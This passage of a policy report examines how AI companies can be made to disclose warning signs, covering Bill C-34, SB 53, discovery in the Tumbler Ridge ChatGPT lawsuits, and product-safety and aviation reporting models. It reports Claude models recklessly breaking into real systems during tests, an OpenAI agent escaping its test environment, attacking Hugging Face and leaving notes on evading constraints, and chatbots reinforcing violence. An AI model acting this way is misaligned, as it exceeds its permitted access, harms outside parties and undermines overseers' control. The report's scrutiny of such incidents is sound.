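Section 58(1)(f) would require the company's safety plan to set out its criteria, "if any", for telling the police that a user might kill or seriously injure another person. In the banned user's case, this would reveal the company's threshold for contacting the police. A company without criteria could apparently comply by saying so.

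Section 58(1)(g) covers the number of such referrals, the agencies that received them and the circumstances. The June decision produced no referral, so it would not appear. Even a call to the police after the attack might not count, because the clause concerns content suggesting that someone *will* commit violence, and by then the attacker was dead. A plan could accurately list zero referrals even if staff had considered and rejected two hundred that year.

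Section 58(1)(k) would require companies to summarise the findings of any research on harmful behaviour by their chatbots. If a provider's own study had found that its model went along with violent fantasies, the regulator and the public should see a summary before anyone died. This is the bill's most useful clause for learning what a company knew, but a company would have nothing to disclose if it had not commissioned such research.

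Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* likewise interprets the bill as requiring companies to publish policies and statistics rather than report incidents. It adds that the published plans could help plaintiffs build class actions. The new Commission could compel documents and testimony, but only to check compliance with the act. The act does not require companies to refer anyone to the police.

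The bill also has weaker record-keeping rules for chatbots than for social media. Section 41 requires a social media company that blocks content inciting violence to keep that content and related data for one year, since an investigation may need them. The chatbot division has no such requirement. A one-year rule would have covered the eight months between the user's ban and the attack.

The House of Commons of Canada text postpones deciding whether companies should have a legal duty to notify the police, a question British Columbia's premier raised after the shooting. The minister must start a review within three years of the review section taking effect, and the review must recommend whether to create that duty.

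### Older duties that start with what a firm learns

American product-safety law has dealt with company knowledge for decades, and parts of it are far more demanding.

Congress introduced early-warning reporting for vehicles in 2000, after deadly tyre failures on Ford Explorers. Larger manufacturers send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) quarterly figures on death and injury claims, complaints, warranty claims and field reports. The agency can then look for patterns that the manufacturer has missed or ignored. Once a manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists, it must report the defect within five working days. The report must include a chronology of the main events that led to the decision, including when the manufacturer received warranty claims and field reports.

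In February 2014, General Motors recalled cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The chronology it filed that month began in 2004, and an update in March moved the first sign of the defect back to 2001. In May the company agreed to pay $35 million for reporting the defect late. Such a chronology is almost exactly what this report means by retrospective disclosure, but none of the AI laws above explicitly requires one.

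Medical-device makers have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again, so near misses count too. For these reports, the 30 days generally start when *any* employee becomes aware of the event. In the warehouse case, a similar rule would count the reviewer who read the conversation on 5 March, even if no manager heard about it.

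Sellers of consumer products must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. This applies even if nobody has been hurt. In December 2018, the exercise company Peloton received its first report of someone being pulled under its Tread+ treadmill. By the time it notified the Commission, it had more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects going under the machine, including one of a child's death. In 2023 it agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million for reporting late and for distributing treadmills after the recall.

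These duties would suit warning signs about a chatbot's behavior much better than warning signs about a user. If a chatbot tends to reinforce violent thinking, complaints build up and the maker can fix the product, as with a faulty treadmill. But a dangerous user is not a product defect, and a law that made companies report every worrying conversation within 24 hours would give a safety agency a huge collection of private messages, most of them from people who will never hurt anyone.

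### Cruise and the report that left out the dragging

A reporting law also depends on the company giving a full account. The best-documented failure to give one involves a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

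Cruise met regulators and city officials the next day. By then more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired. Staff planned to play the full video rather than describe the dragging themselves, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody described the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The department learned about the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver.

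NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Cruise sent its first report the day after the collision but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and its follow-up ten days later left this out too. A bad connection is a less plausible excuse for these omissions than for those in its meetings with regulators. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them in the meetings. The Department of Justice took a harsher view of the written report. In a November 2024 deal, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine. The deal let it avoid prosecution if it kept to the terms. Cruise had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's Public Utilities Commission $112,500.

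These penalties came to about $2.1 million. The other consequences were far more serious: Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled 950 cars and lost its chief executive, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis. For a company deciding whether to file a frank report, the risk to its permits probably matters more than the fine.

Cruise filed quickly, with the right agency, but left out the most important fact, the car's second movement. Regulators discovered the omission because a video existed and another agency knew about the movement. An AI company's decision not to refer a user to the police leaves no physical evidence in public. If the company's report to a regulator said "we banned the account for a policy violation" and left out a recommendation to call the police, the omission could be discovered only through the company's own staff and records.

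### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic published a fuller account of failures in 2026, though apparently no reporting law required it to. Between 30 July and 9 September, it disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. None of the incidents, as Anthropic described them, would meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

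Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a human configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models found evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it and carried on recklessly. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

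Those signs appeared during the incidents and were presumably also in the test logs, where an employee could have seen them. As with OpenAI's late discovery of the attacker's second account, a complete disclosure would give, for each incident, the date the log first contained evidence that the target was real and the date a person first read that evidence.

### What employees may disclose

If a company's report is incomplete, an employee may be the only person able to correct it. SB 53 has the most specific protections for AI staff, but they cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific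 and substantial danger to the public.

Within those limits, the protection is strong. A developer may not retaliate against an employee for a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern through it. They must share these reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, except with any who are accused in them. Late amendments removed contractors from the protection.

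New York dropped AI whistleblower protections from the final version of its AI safety law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general labour law still protects workers who tell a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if fewer than fifty people could be harmed. In the EU, a general whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, and it can protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. Bill C-34 would let employees ask the Commission to keep their identity secret, but that would be little help if their employer guessed who spoke.

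SB 53's special protections would probably not cover an employee in San Francisco who read the banned user's conversations in June, failed to persuade the company to alert the police, and then called the Canadian police. One potential gunman is not a catastrophic risk under the act, and the company did not break the act by staying silent. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of suspected legal violations, but it is doubtful that declining to refer a user to the police is one. An employee who told a newspaper after the shooting would have an even weaker claim to protection, because SB 53 does not list the press among the protected recipients.

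## Who can force a company to hand over its records, and what can it withhold?

If no reporting law applies and no employee speaks up, anyone who wants a company's records has to force it to hand them over. Police can get a warrant, some regulators can issue their own orders, and people who sue can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other its relevant documents. Coroners in some countries have separate powers. A company that is forced to hand over records can still contest whether the public may read them.

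### Warrants, regulators' orders and lawsuits

A warrant is usually the quickest way to get a company's records. In the warehouse case, American police would have to persuade a judge that the man's account probably held evidence of a crime. The judge would then order the provider to produce his conversations. The police would have less reason to ask for the messages in which reviewers discussed him, because they suspect the man, not the company. His chats might become public if prosecutors read them aloud at his trial. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed herself, so there will be no trial, and the RCMP has no obvious occasion to publish what it holds.

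A regulator can often demand records without going to a judge first, but the company can challenge the demand in court. OpenAI went to court instead of producing records that British Columbia's privacy commissioner had been seeking for eight months. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC's *Newsroom* lists the challenge under 27 October. Before this challenge, Canadian law professor Teresa Scassa wrote in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* that large American technology companies tend to dispute Canadian privacy commissioners' authority over them, citing Facebook and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI.

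Even if the commissioner wins, the order may not cover the evidence most in dispute, which is the messages that OpenAI's employees sent one another in June 2025. According to Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026), the investigation concerns how ChatGPT uses personal information in its replies, and whether that use is appropriate when replies might influence behaviour. The commissioner needs the conversations to investigate this, but probably not the employees' messages.

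Discovery gives the deepest access to a company's records. Under American federal rules, a plaintiff can demand material that is relevant to a claim or defence, unless it is privileged or the burden of producing it is out of proportion to the case. The claims therefore determine what the plaintiff can see. Edelson (2026), the law firm that filed seven of the Tumbler Ridge cases in April, lists negligence, product liability, and aiding and abetting among its claims. A negligence claim makes records of the decision not to call the police relevant, and a product liability claim makes ChatGPT's replies and OpenAI's tests of the model relevant.

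The location of the court also affects what evidence each side can get. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the police officers, school officials and mental-health providers are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel them to testify. Those witnesses know what a call to the RCMP might have changed. But much of the evidence about the June decision is presumably in San Francisco, and American rules make it easier to obtain. They let each side question up to ten witnesses under oath before trial without special permission, while British Columbia's rules normally give a plaintiff seven hours with one representative of a company. A plaintiff there might never get to question both the investigators and the executives who allegedly overruled them. An American statute allows people in foreign lawsuits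 to ask a US court for evidence, but the judge can refuse.

### What opponents see and the public does not

Most of what a company hands over in discovery stays private. A protective order typically lets the opposing lawyers and their experts read it and forbids them to pass it on.

The largest test of this arrangement for a chatbot came in New York, where newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement won access to 20 million ChatGPT logs. OpenAI (2025) objected in a December brief that disclosing so many logs was far out of proportion to the case, but Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection the following month. *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*, by the law firm Pearl Cohen, explains that he thought three safeguards were enough: a sample cut down from billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. He also considered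 the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phone calls had been secretly recorded, because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI (ruling quoted by the law firm Jones Walker).

Those safeguards suit a search for patterns among strangers. They would do little to protect privacy in the Tumbler Ridge chats, because readers would still know who wrote them if the attacker's name were removed.

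The public has a much stronger claim to see a document once a party files it with the court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which is hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases, begins its account of the law with the public's "right to know" in *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), issued in a copyright case against Anthropic. A party that wants to seal a document bearing on the central issues of a case must give compelling reasons backed by specific facts, and embarrassment is not enough.

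### The order of 3 December 2026

OpenAI and Altman asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of that court to keep the Tumbler Ridge chat logs sealed. The plaintiffs evidently had the logs by then, because they had proposed redactions.

Corley denied the company's request. The Canadian Press reported that she found no specific, compelling reason for secrecy that outweighed the public's access. She also called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already described many of the conversations.

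OpenAI's legal arguments all relied on the interests of others. It pointed to the RCMP's continuing investigation, but Corley answered that the RCMP had not asked her to seal anything. She dismissed OpenAI's appeal to British Columbia's privacy law as a "vague reference" and noted that no person or body from the province had asserted a privacy interest, though the motions had been pending for more than a month. The provincial government opposed the seal. OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts what providers may disclose of their users' messages, but Corley found that the company had not shown the Act applies to ChatGPT.

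Her point about press coverage implies that someone who leaks part of a sealed record can help to unseal the rest. Mother Jones's unnamed sources left OpenAI with less to protect. That probably made little difference to this order, because OpenAI's other arguments were so weak, but a court that gave leaks great weight would reward people for breaking a seal.

The redactions are narrow, and the plaintiffs requested them. Passages in which ChatGPT gave "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons remain sealed for now, and the parties have 14 days to meet about a narrower proposal. These passages may include some of the best evidence of how much the chatbot helped, so a jury could eventually see more damaging evidence than the public does. The plaintiffs also wanted to redact potential sexual content involving a minor. Corley refused because the user had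 identified herself as a minor with mental-health problems, and ChatGPT's responses to such a person are a central issue in the cases.

She set the release for 8 December. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, adds that the plaintiffs will file amended complaints that day, quoting extensively from the chats. The parties have seven days from the order to discuss redactions to the complete logs. If that is right, the passages the plaintiffs chose may appear before the full logs, and those passages alone may give a one-sided picture of ChatGPT's conduct.

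### Does the Stored Communications Act cover a chatbot?

Congress passed the Act in 1986 with early email and data-storage services in mind. It forbids companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from disclosing the contents, with some exceptions. A sender or recipient can consent to disclosure, and police can get a warrant. A company can also volunteer messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury. Courts have found no exception for civil subpoenas, so a plaintiff who wants somebody's emails generally has to get them from that person rather than from Google.

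If the Act covered ChatGPT, OpenAI could therefore have refused to give the plaintiffs the conversations. The plaintiffs would have needed consent from whoever administers the attacker's estate. In 2017, Massachusetts's highest court held that a dead man's personal representatives could consent to the release of his Yahoo emails.

The Act's definitions are hard to apply to ChatGPT because they assume a company that carries communications between people. One covers services that let users "send or receive" electronic communications. A ChatGPT user sends text, but to OpenAI's own computers, and if OpenAI is the recipient, it can consent to disclosure without the user's agreement. Another definition covers remote storage and processing, which describes a chatbot better, but it protects the contents only if the provider has no authority to look at them for purposes other than storage and processing.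 OpenAI scans conversations for danger and trains models on many of them. So the case against coverage looks stronger, but Corley decided only that OpenAI had not proved its point. Another court could disagree after hearing a fuller argument.

Winning on this question could make it harder for OpenAI to warn the police. Without a warrant, the company would have to fit each referral into one of the Act's exceptions. OpenAI's test of "imminent and credible risk" is close to the emergency exception, but referrals made under a lower threshold might not fit any exception unless a user's acceptance of OpenAI's terms counted as consent. The emergency exception also covers only American authorities, so OpenAI would have a stronger legal basis for calling the FBI than the RCMP.

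The Act would protect the company's own records much less. It allows providers to give private parties information other than the contents of messages, such as the date of a ban. It was also not written to protect a debate among employees about whether to call the police.

### The privacy case for secrecy

OpenAI had its own reasons to want the logs sealed, but the privacy interests it cited are real. The attacker was a teenager in distress when she wrote to ChatGPT, and she probably did not expect strangers to read her messages. She cannot object now. A general rule on disclosing dead users' logs would also apply to people who die by suicide and have harmed nobody, even though many people will feel that this attacker lost any say when she killed eight people.

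The people she wrote about have a better claim to privacy. Teenagers tell chatbots about their parents, classmates and doctors, and some of the people in these logs may be survivors or relatives of the dead. Corley gave weight to the fact that no individual had come forward, but people can't object to a passage in a sealed log if they don't know it exists. Faisal reports that some identifying information will stay sealed. That helps with names, but a description can be enough to identify someone in a town of about 2,400 people.

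The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* raises the same problem about the New York case, where the users had no stake in the lawsuit and no chance to defend their information. Judges already appoint guardians to represent children in lawsuits. A judge could similarly appoint an independent lawyer to read a set of logs before release and represent the people named in them. This would be better than relying on a defendant that also wants to protect itself.

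Other users may also become more guarded. Altman argued in 2025 that conversations with an AI deserve confidentiality similar to that of talks with a doctor or lawyer. If people expect courts to publish their chats, some of those with violent or suicidal thoughts will stop typing them, and the provider will have fewer signals to notice. We don't know how many would stop. One ChatGPT user objected in a motion that a court order to preserve chats could amount to a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who had issued the order, rejected the motion and wrote that "the judiciary is not a law enforcement agency". But Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned in *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users* that police and private litigants would sooner or later seek chat histories just as they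 already seek search histories.

The case for releasing the Tumbler Ridge logs is stronger. ChatGPT's replies are the main evidence on whether the product made an attack more likely, and OpenAI asked to seal everything rather than only the passages whose release would hurt somebody. An order to publish the chats of a user who had merely been flagged would be much harder to defend.

### Four cases, and who held the evidence

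Plaintiffs' need for these powers depends on what they already have.

| Case | What the plaintiffs had | What the company held |
|---|---|---|
| Raine v. OpenAI | Their son's conversations | Flag scores and any record of human review |
| Adams's estate v. OpenAI (the Soelberg killing) | Videos the killer had posted of some chats | The full conversations, and any flags |
| Gavalas v. Google | The son's conversations | Alleged internal flags |
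| Benavides v. Tesla | The car's damaged computer | A copy of the crash data |

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and quoted them when they sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened. The chats alone can't prove this. Anyone with a transcript can score it for self-harm afterwards, using a free tool that OpenAI offers developers, but only the company's records can show which scores its systems produced while Adam was alive and whether an employee saw them.

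OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed the Raines' son to seek help more than 100 times and that the family had quoted selectively. It filed the transcripts under seal, which may have spared the family some pain but also left outsiders unable to check either side's selection from them. Discovery can also be hard on bereaved families. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's lawyers asked the Raines for photographs, videos and eulogies from their son's memorial.

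Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, after posting videos of conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to support his delusions. Adams was not the account holder, so her estate could not request the chats as her own data. The estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December and alleged that OpenAI had declined to provide the full chat history. The alleged refusal conflicts with OpenAI's argument in the Raine case that a fair reader needs the whole conversation.

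Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025 after weeks of conversations with Google's chatbot, Gemini. His father sued in March 2026, alleging that Gemini had drawn his son into a delusion and that Google's internal flags had led to no intervention. Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. Anyone who reads the conversations can check that reply. But the main allegation about what Google knew concerns the flags, and Gavalas's father needs Google's files to learn what they recorded and whether anyone read them.

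Benavides v. Tesla shows how a second copy of crash data can help plaintiffs get records that a company says it cannot find. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. For years Tesla said it could not find key data from the crash. The Washington Post reported that the plaintiffs then hired a hacker, who recovered the data from the car's computer. It showed that the car had sent a record to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and deleted its local copy. Tesla then found the file. Its lawyers told the jury that the company had been clumsy but had not deliberately hidden anything. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible, leaving it owing about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

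Without the computer from the wreck, the plaintiffs might have had to accept Tesla's word that it had no such record. The Raine and Gavalas families might have to accept each provider's word about what it flagged, because a provider's moderation records aren't also stored on users' phones or laptops.

### Lawyers and trade secrets

Even in discovery, a company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege covers what employees tell a company's lawyers so that the lawyers can give legal advice. It does not cover the facts themselves. In the warehouse case, a reviewer could refuse to say what she told the company's lawyer after the stabbings, but she would have to say what she read on 5 March.

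Copying a lawyer into a business discussion doesn't make it privileged either. In the New York copyright litigation, OpenAI tried to withhold Slack messages and emails about its training data. Wang ordered it to produce most of them because they did not qualify as legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). The same dispute could arise over Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's investigators and its legal department both report to Kwon. Any legal advice in June 2025 on whether the company could lawfully call the RCMP is probably privileged, but an investigator's view that the user was dangerous probably isn't.

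Investigations after an event are harder to classify. Companies often have lawyers commission them, partly to claim protection for the report, but courts sometimes reject that claim. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway.

Most American appeals courts, including the one that covers California, have held that a company that shows a privileged report to a government agency gives up the privilege against everyone else. If an AI provider sent a regulator its lawyers' frank account of a missed warning, it could expect the victims' lawyers to ask for that account next. Its lawyers would therefore advise it to disclose less, even if it had little to hide.

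Trade secrecy gives a company weaker protection, because a judge can seal the sensitive details and release the rest. In a copyright case against Meta, the *Order on Sealing Requests* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the company withhold the names of its negotiating partners, but not its spending on generative AI or its revenue estimates. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025) reported that Judge Wang in New York refused to seal filings that OpenAI said contained "proprietary information" about its technology.

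A provider has a better argument for keeping its detection methods secret, since users who knew exactly what triggers a flag could avoid it. That would justify redacting how a classifier works, but not the date it flagged a particular killer.

### Deletion and the duty to preserve

None of these powers can recover a record the company has properly destroyed. Under American law, a company must usually start preserving evidence when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it then loses electronic records through carelessness, a judge can order steps to repair the damage. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to presume the missing records were unfavourable, require proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them.

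A duty to preserve records that begins only when a company expects a lawsuit does little to protect evidence of earlier warning signs. When OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025, she had not hurt anyone, and the company had little reason to expect a lawsuit about her. Unless some other rule applied, its ordinary deletion schedule governed her file until the shooting. Her conversations survived, but another company might delete reviewers' notes on a dismissed flag within eight months without breaching any duty to preserve them.

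Courts can also go too far in making companies keep records. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's outputs for the newspapers' case. The order covered even deleted and temporary chats (Belanger, 2025, *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*). OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises. Stein upheld the order in June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats to hide copyright infringement (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*).

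The obligation to keep new chats ended that September. The law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) advises companies that want such an obligation lifted to record how much data they are keeping, what it costs and how it affects privacy. OpenAI had kept a great many deleted and temporary chats, but the sample of 20 million logs that the court later ordered left them out, according to Anderson Kill, another law firm.

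The newspapers still complained that too much had disappeared. In a filing described in Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, they alleged that OpenAI would not share "the most basic information" about its deletions, and that Microsoft had managed to preserve the logs of its Copilot chatbot. Outsiders need to know what a company normally deletes, and when, to tell whether a gap in its records is suspicious.

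A preservation demand about a specific event avoids much of this trouble. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, in a letter to Altman published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They relied on press reports and on Hugging Face's technical account, which described more than 17,000 hostile actions by the agent. They alleged that OpenAI learned its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI.

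Several of the categories cover what OpenAI knew earlier. The attorneys general asked for records of any previous intrusion by an OpenAI model, and of notes that an agent had reportedly left for future versions of itself about how to escape the company's internal constraints, both of which would be product signals. They also asked for any concerns, complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing, which would include organisational signals such as an employee's ignored warning. Separately, they demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers.

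The letter is not a court order, and OpenAI would not break the law simply by disagreeing with it. But the attorneys general warned that if they sued, there could be penalties for destroying evidence, and after that warning OpenAI could hardly claim that it had not expected a lawsuit. American authorities can also compel communications companies to keep existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a warrant or court order. Because that power comes from the Stored Communications Act, OpenAI could contest it by arguing the opposite of what it argued to Corley.

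The last category in the letter is too broad. It covers all materials relating to any employee who was involved in the other topics or knew about them, which, read literally, includes payroll records and holiday requests. Limiting the request to those employees' messages about the tests, from a stated date before the intrusion, would protect the useful evidence and be easier to enforce.

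## How does aviation collect warnings without punishing those who report them?

Subpoenas and preservation letters get records from unwilling companies. Aviation regulators have similar powers, but they also learn about many near misses because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report them voluntarily.

The American system for collecting safety warnings grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, on 1 December 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too soon. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.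 Chatbot providers could repeat this failure. If one quietly fixed its model's tendency to encourage delusions, it would protect only its own users, and a competitor's users might die because of the same fault.

Aviation now has two systems for learning from near misses and accidents, and people often confuse them. Confidential reporting collects accounts of near misses from those involved, while accident investigation establishes how a crash happened. The promise of leniency applies to confidential reporting, and in the United States it does not cover accidents.

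### From a pilot's form to a public database

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports because it recognised that its own enforcement role would discourage people from reporting. NASA has run the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. Its analysts include retired controllers, mechanics and pilots, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

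NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe how NASA handles a report:

1. Anyone can report an unsafe event or condition, online or by post. The form includes a strip with the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the accident investigators and the FAA with the names still on it. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, also with names.
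3. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix it.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.
5. Reports that analysts select for fuller study enter a public database without names. NASA destroys the originals.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for these reports, and says that NASA has never breached confidentiality. After NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter, it no longer has the reporter's name.

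The system received about 400 reports a month at first and about 8,800 a month in 2023. The total had passed 2.3 million by April 2026. Of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 and mechanics sent 260. Most reports probably never get a full analysis. An old article by InvestigateWest, a news organisation, said 20% were fully processed. At that time, the system's funding had been flat since 1997.

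NASA had issued more than 8,150 hazard alerts by April 2026, but it cannot order anyone to act on them. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake the pavement for part of the active airfield. NASA's other examples of success are similarly small, such as a corrected chart.

### What the reporter gets in return

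A pilot who reports a mistake may still face the FAA if it learns of the mistake elsewhere, for example from a controller. The agency can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found the same person in violation during the previous five years.
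- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date they knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot met the deadline, so filing a report works like insurance.

If the scheme had existed in 1974, it could have protected the crew that missed the mountain, but not the TWA crew, even if they had survived. In the warehouse case, a scheme like the ASRS could have protected the reviewer if she had realised in March that she was closing flags too quickly to read them properly, and had reported it then. A report about that case made after the stabbings on 20 July would have gone to investigators with her name on it. Such a scheme can help a company find a weakness before anyone gets hurt, but it gives people no reason to come forward afterwards.

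The waiver also binds only the FAA. It does not stop an airline from disciplining its pilot or an injured passenger from suing.

Organisations that volunteer information get a different kind of protection. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an order that the FAA finalised on 28 October 2026. The order covers reports and risk assessments that participants share through the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry. The FAA will generally withhold this material from public-records requests, possibly permanently, though it may release totals or versions without names. The order does not protect information about reckless conduct, intentional falsification or possible crimes. As Ryan describes it, the order also gives companies no immunity from lawsuits.

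### What investigators can see, and what a jury can

After an accident, countries follow common rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2016) makes the country where an accident happened responsible for the investigation, which is run by an authority with full control over it. Investigators get unrestricted access to the wreckage and flight recorders, and they must work separately from any proceedings about blame. The country that made the aircraft may send a representative, along with advisers whom the manufacturer proposes. The representative and advisers see all the relevant evidence, but they may not reveal findings without permission.

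The investigating country should publish its final report within a year if possible. If it can't, it must publish an update on each anniversary. ICAO has since revised the rules in *Annex 13* (2024), which superseded all earlier editions on 28 November 2024.

The 2016 rules give special protection to cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and investigators' opinions. A country may release them for purposes other than investigation only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to this and future investigations. Even then, the public must not hear the cockpit audio. ICAO reasons that people may stop talking openly to investigators if others can use their words for purposes unrelated to safety.

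The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a board report as evidence in a civil lawsuit for damages. eCFR's *Title 49*, the government's online text of the transport regulations, narrows this ban by defining the board's accident report as the one containing its determinations, including the probable cause. Investigators also write separate factual reports, and Alan Armstrong Law, a law firm, cites the same regulation to argue that no statute keeps those out of court.

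A family suing an airline can therefore use the altitude readings in a factual report but not the board's view that the crew caused the crash. Judges sometimes find it hard to separate facts from the board's opinions. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a Washington state case in which one side argued that it was using only facts, but the court struck out the report and parts of an expert's statement based on it.

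A judge can let a party obtain unpublished parts of a cockpit transcript if a fair trial requires them. Under the U.S. Code's *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts*, a court that admits these parts as evidence must seal them.

An AI investigation board could follow the same division. In the warehouse case, it might publish that a reviewer opened the conversation on 5 March and spent forty seconds on it. The victims could use that fact in court. If the board also concluded that rushed reviews had caused the missed warning, the victims would have to prove that with their own evidence.

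### Where just culture draws the line

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) goes further than the American scheme, because it obliges aviation staff to report significant risks and limits punishment by their employers as well as by the state. A pilot or mechanic must report an event within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and the employer then has 72 hours to tell the authority. If the employer's analysis identifies a safety risk, the employer must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days of the original report and, normally, final results within three months.

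The regulation bases its protections on just culture, which it defines as a culture in which people are not punished for acts or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Employers may not penalise staff because of what a report contains. Authorities may not use the report against the reporter, or anyone it mentions, in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. Countries can choose to extend this protection to civil and criminal cases.

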